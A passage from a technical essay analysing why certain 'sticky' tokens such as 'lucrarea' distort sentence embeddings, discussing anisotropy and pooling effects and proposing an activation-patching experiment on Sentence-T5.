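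The direction of an added token's hidden state matters as well as its length. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) found that the hidden states within a text tend to point in more similar directions in fine-tuned text encoders than in the pretrained models they come from, particularly in later layers. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) found that hidden states are also more closely aligned in RoBERTa than in BERT. An added token whose hidden state shares the common direction hardly changes the direction of the average. A token can be sticky through pooling only if its hidden state points in a different direction, and a longer hidden-state vector then strengthens the effect.

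*Mind Your Special Tokens!* (Musacchio, 2026) reports related evidence from models that embed both images and text. Models that use the last position as the embedding were highly sensitive to whether a text ended in punctuation or a newline, while models that average across positions were not. Adding a dedicated end marker removed the sensitivity. How much a stray token matters can therefore depend on the pooling rule, so the explanation for a sticky token may differ between Sentence-T5 and a model that pools differently.

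### The conjecture about anisotropy

Separately from the attention analysis, Chen and colleagues conjecture that anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a cone, makes sticky tokens possible. All 40 models are anisotropic, with average token similarities from about 0.19 to 0.88. A sticky token would pull a sentence's embedding toward a focal point, "potentially the origin". Distant sentences would then move closer together, while sentences that were already close might move apart. They say the conjecture still needs rigorous validation.

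The central direction of the cone is a more plausible focal point than the origin, because cosine similarity ignores length and so doesn't change when an embedding moves straight toward the origin. The central direction also leads to a testable prediction. Let c be the average cosine similarity between unrelated sentences. For a large set of embeddings of length 1, the average of all pairwise similarities is the squared length of their mean vector, so the mean vector has length √c. The average similarity between an embedding and the central direction is also √c.

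A sentence that moves all the way to the centre should therefore end up with an average similarity of √c to other sentences. If the added tokens instead replace its content with that of some arbitrary text, the average should be c:

| Average similarity between unrelated sentences | Sentence moves to the centre | Sentence becomes like an arbitrary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

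Chen and colleagues observed a value near 0.8, which would fit a move to the centre if c is 0.64 and a loss of content if c is 0.80. They compare it with u, which is also about 0.8. But u comes from single tokens, and *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that isolated words may be unlike anything many embedding models saw in training, so u is a doubtful substitute for c. Computing c from the Wikipedia sentences would settle which row applies. Yüksel's nonsense string favours a move to the centre, because a text there would have a higher average similarity than any ordinary sentence, but the string contains tokens besides "lucrarea".

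Even if the conjecture is right, it explains only where the embedding moves. "Lucrarea" and "and" share the same anisotropic space, but only "Lucrarea" is sticky. The difference must come from how strongly each token affects the embedding, through attention, value vectors or the average.

### A proposed experiment

Chen and colleagues published their study in July 2025, and no replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The experiment described here is a proposal, and its outcomes are predictions.

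One would append eight copies of "lucrarea" to each sentence, run Sentence-T5 on the clean and perturbed versions, and patch the perturbed run in three ways:

1. Freeze attention among the original tokens at its clean proportions, without changing the total weight that each head gives to the copies.
2. Set the copies' value vectors to zero wherever an original token reads from them. The copies still take up attention but contribute nothing.
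3. Leave the copies' positions out of the final average.

The second patch adapts Value Zeroing, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced for encoders to measure how much one token's hidden state depends on another token. It argues for changing the value vector rather than the input because a different input would also change the queries and keys. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later used the method in both encoders and decoders. In the proposed experiment, the copies should still read from each other normally. Otherwise the patch would change their own final hidden states, and therefore the average, more than necessary.

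Each explanation predicts a different pattern of recovery:

| Main cause of the shift | Freeze attention | Zero the values | Leave out of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original words attend to each other differently | Large | Large if the change comes from what they read in the copies | Small |
| The original words take up content from the copies | Small | Large | Small |
| The copies absorb attention and supply almost nothing | Small | Small | Small |
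| The copies' own hidden states dominate the average | Small | Small | Large |

Chen and colleagues' account is closest to the first row where it describes disrupted representations, and to the second or third where it describes captured attention. If all three patches have little effect, a fourth can test the third row directly by stopping the original tokens from attending to the copies while keeping the copies in the average. A large recovery would mean that the copies act by drawing attention away from the sentence. The anisotropy conjecture is compatible with every row, so it needs a separate test of whether the embedding moves toward the central direction.

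The causes may also act together, so it makes sense to run all eight combinations of the three patches. To check that the zeros themselves don't cause the effect, one can repeat the second patch with value vectors from eight copies of a normal token that matches "lucrarea" in frequency and position. The normal token's own patches are worth running too, but one should report how far they move the embedding rather than the share of the shift they undo, because a share of a very small shift is mostly noise.

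Testing the eight combinations on all 21 sticky tokens and 21 controls in 1,000 sentences takes 336,000 runs, which is manageable for an encoder with 110 million parameters. Another control would be to split "lucrarea" into smaller pieces, if the vocabulary allows it. If the pieces are much less sticky, the effect comes from that one vocabulary entry and not from the letters or the Romanian word.

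Leaving the copies out of the average takes the least compute of these tests and is the best one to run first, because it needs only the last layer's hidden states from an ordinary run.
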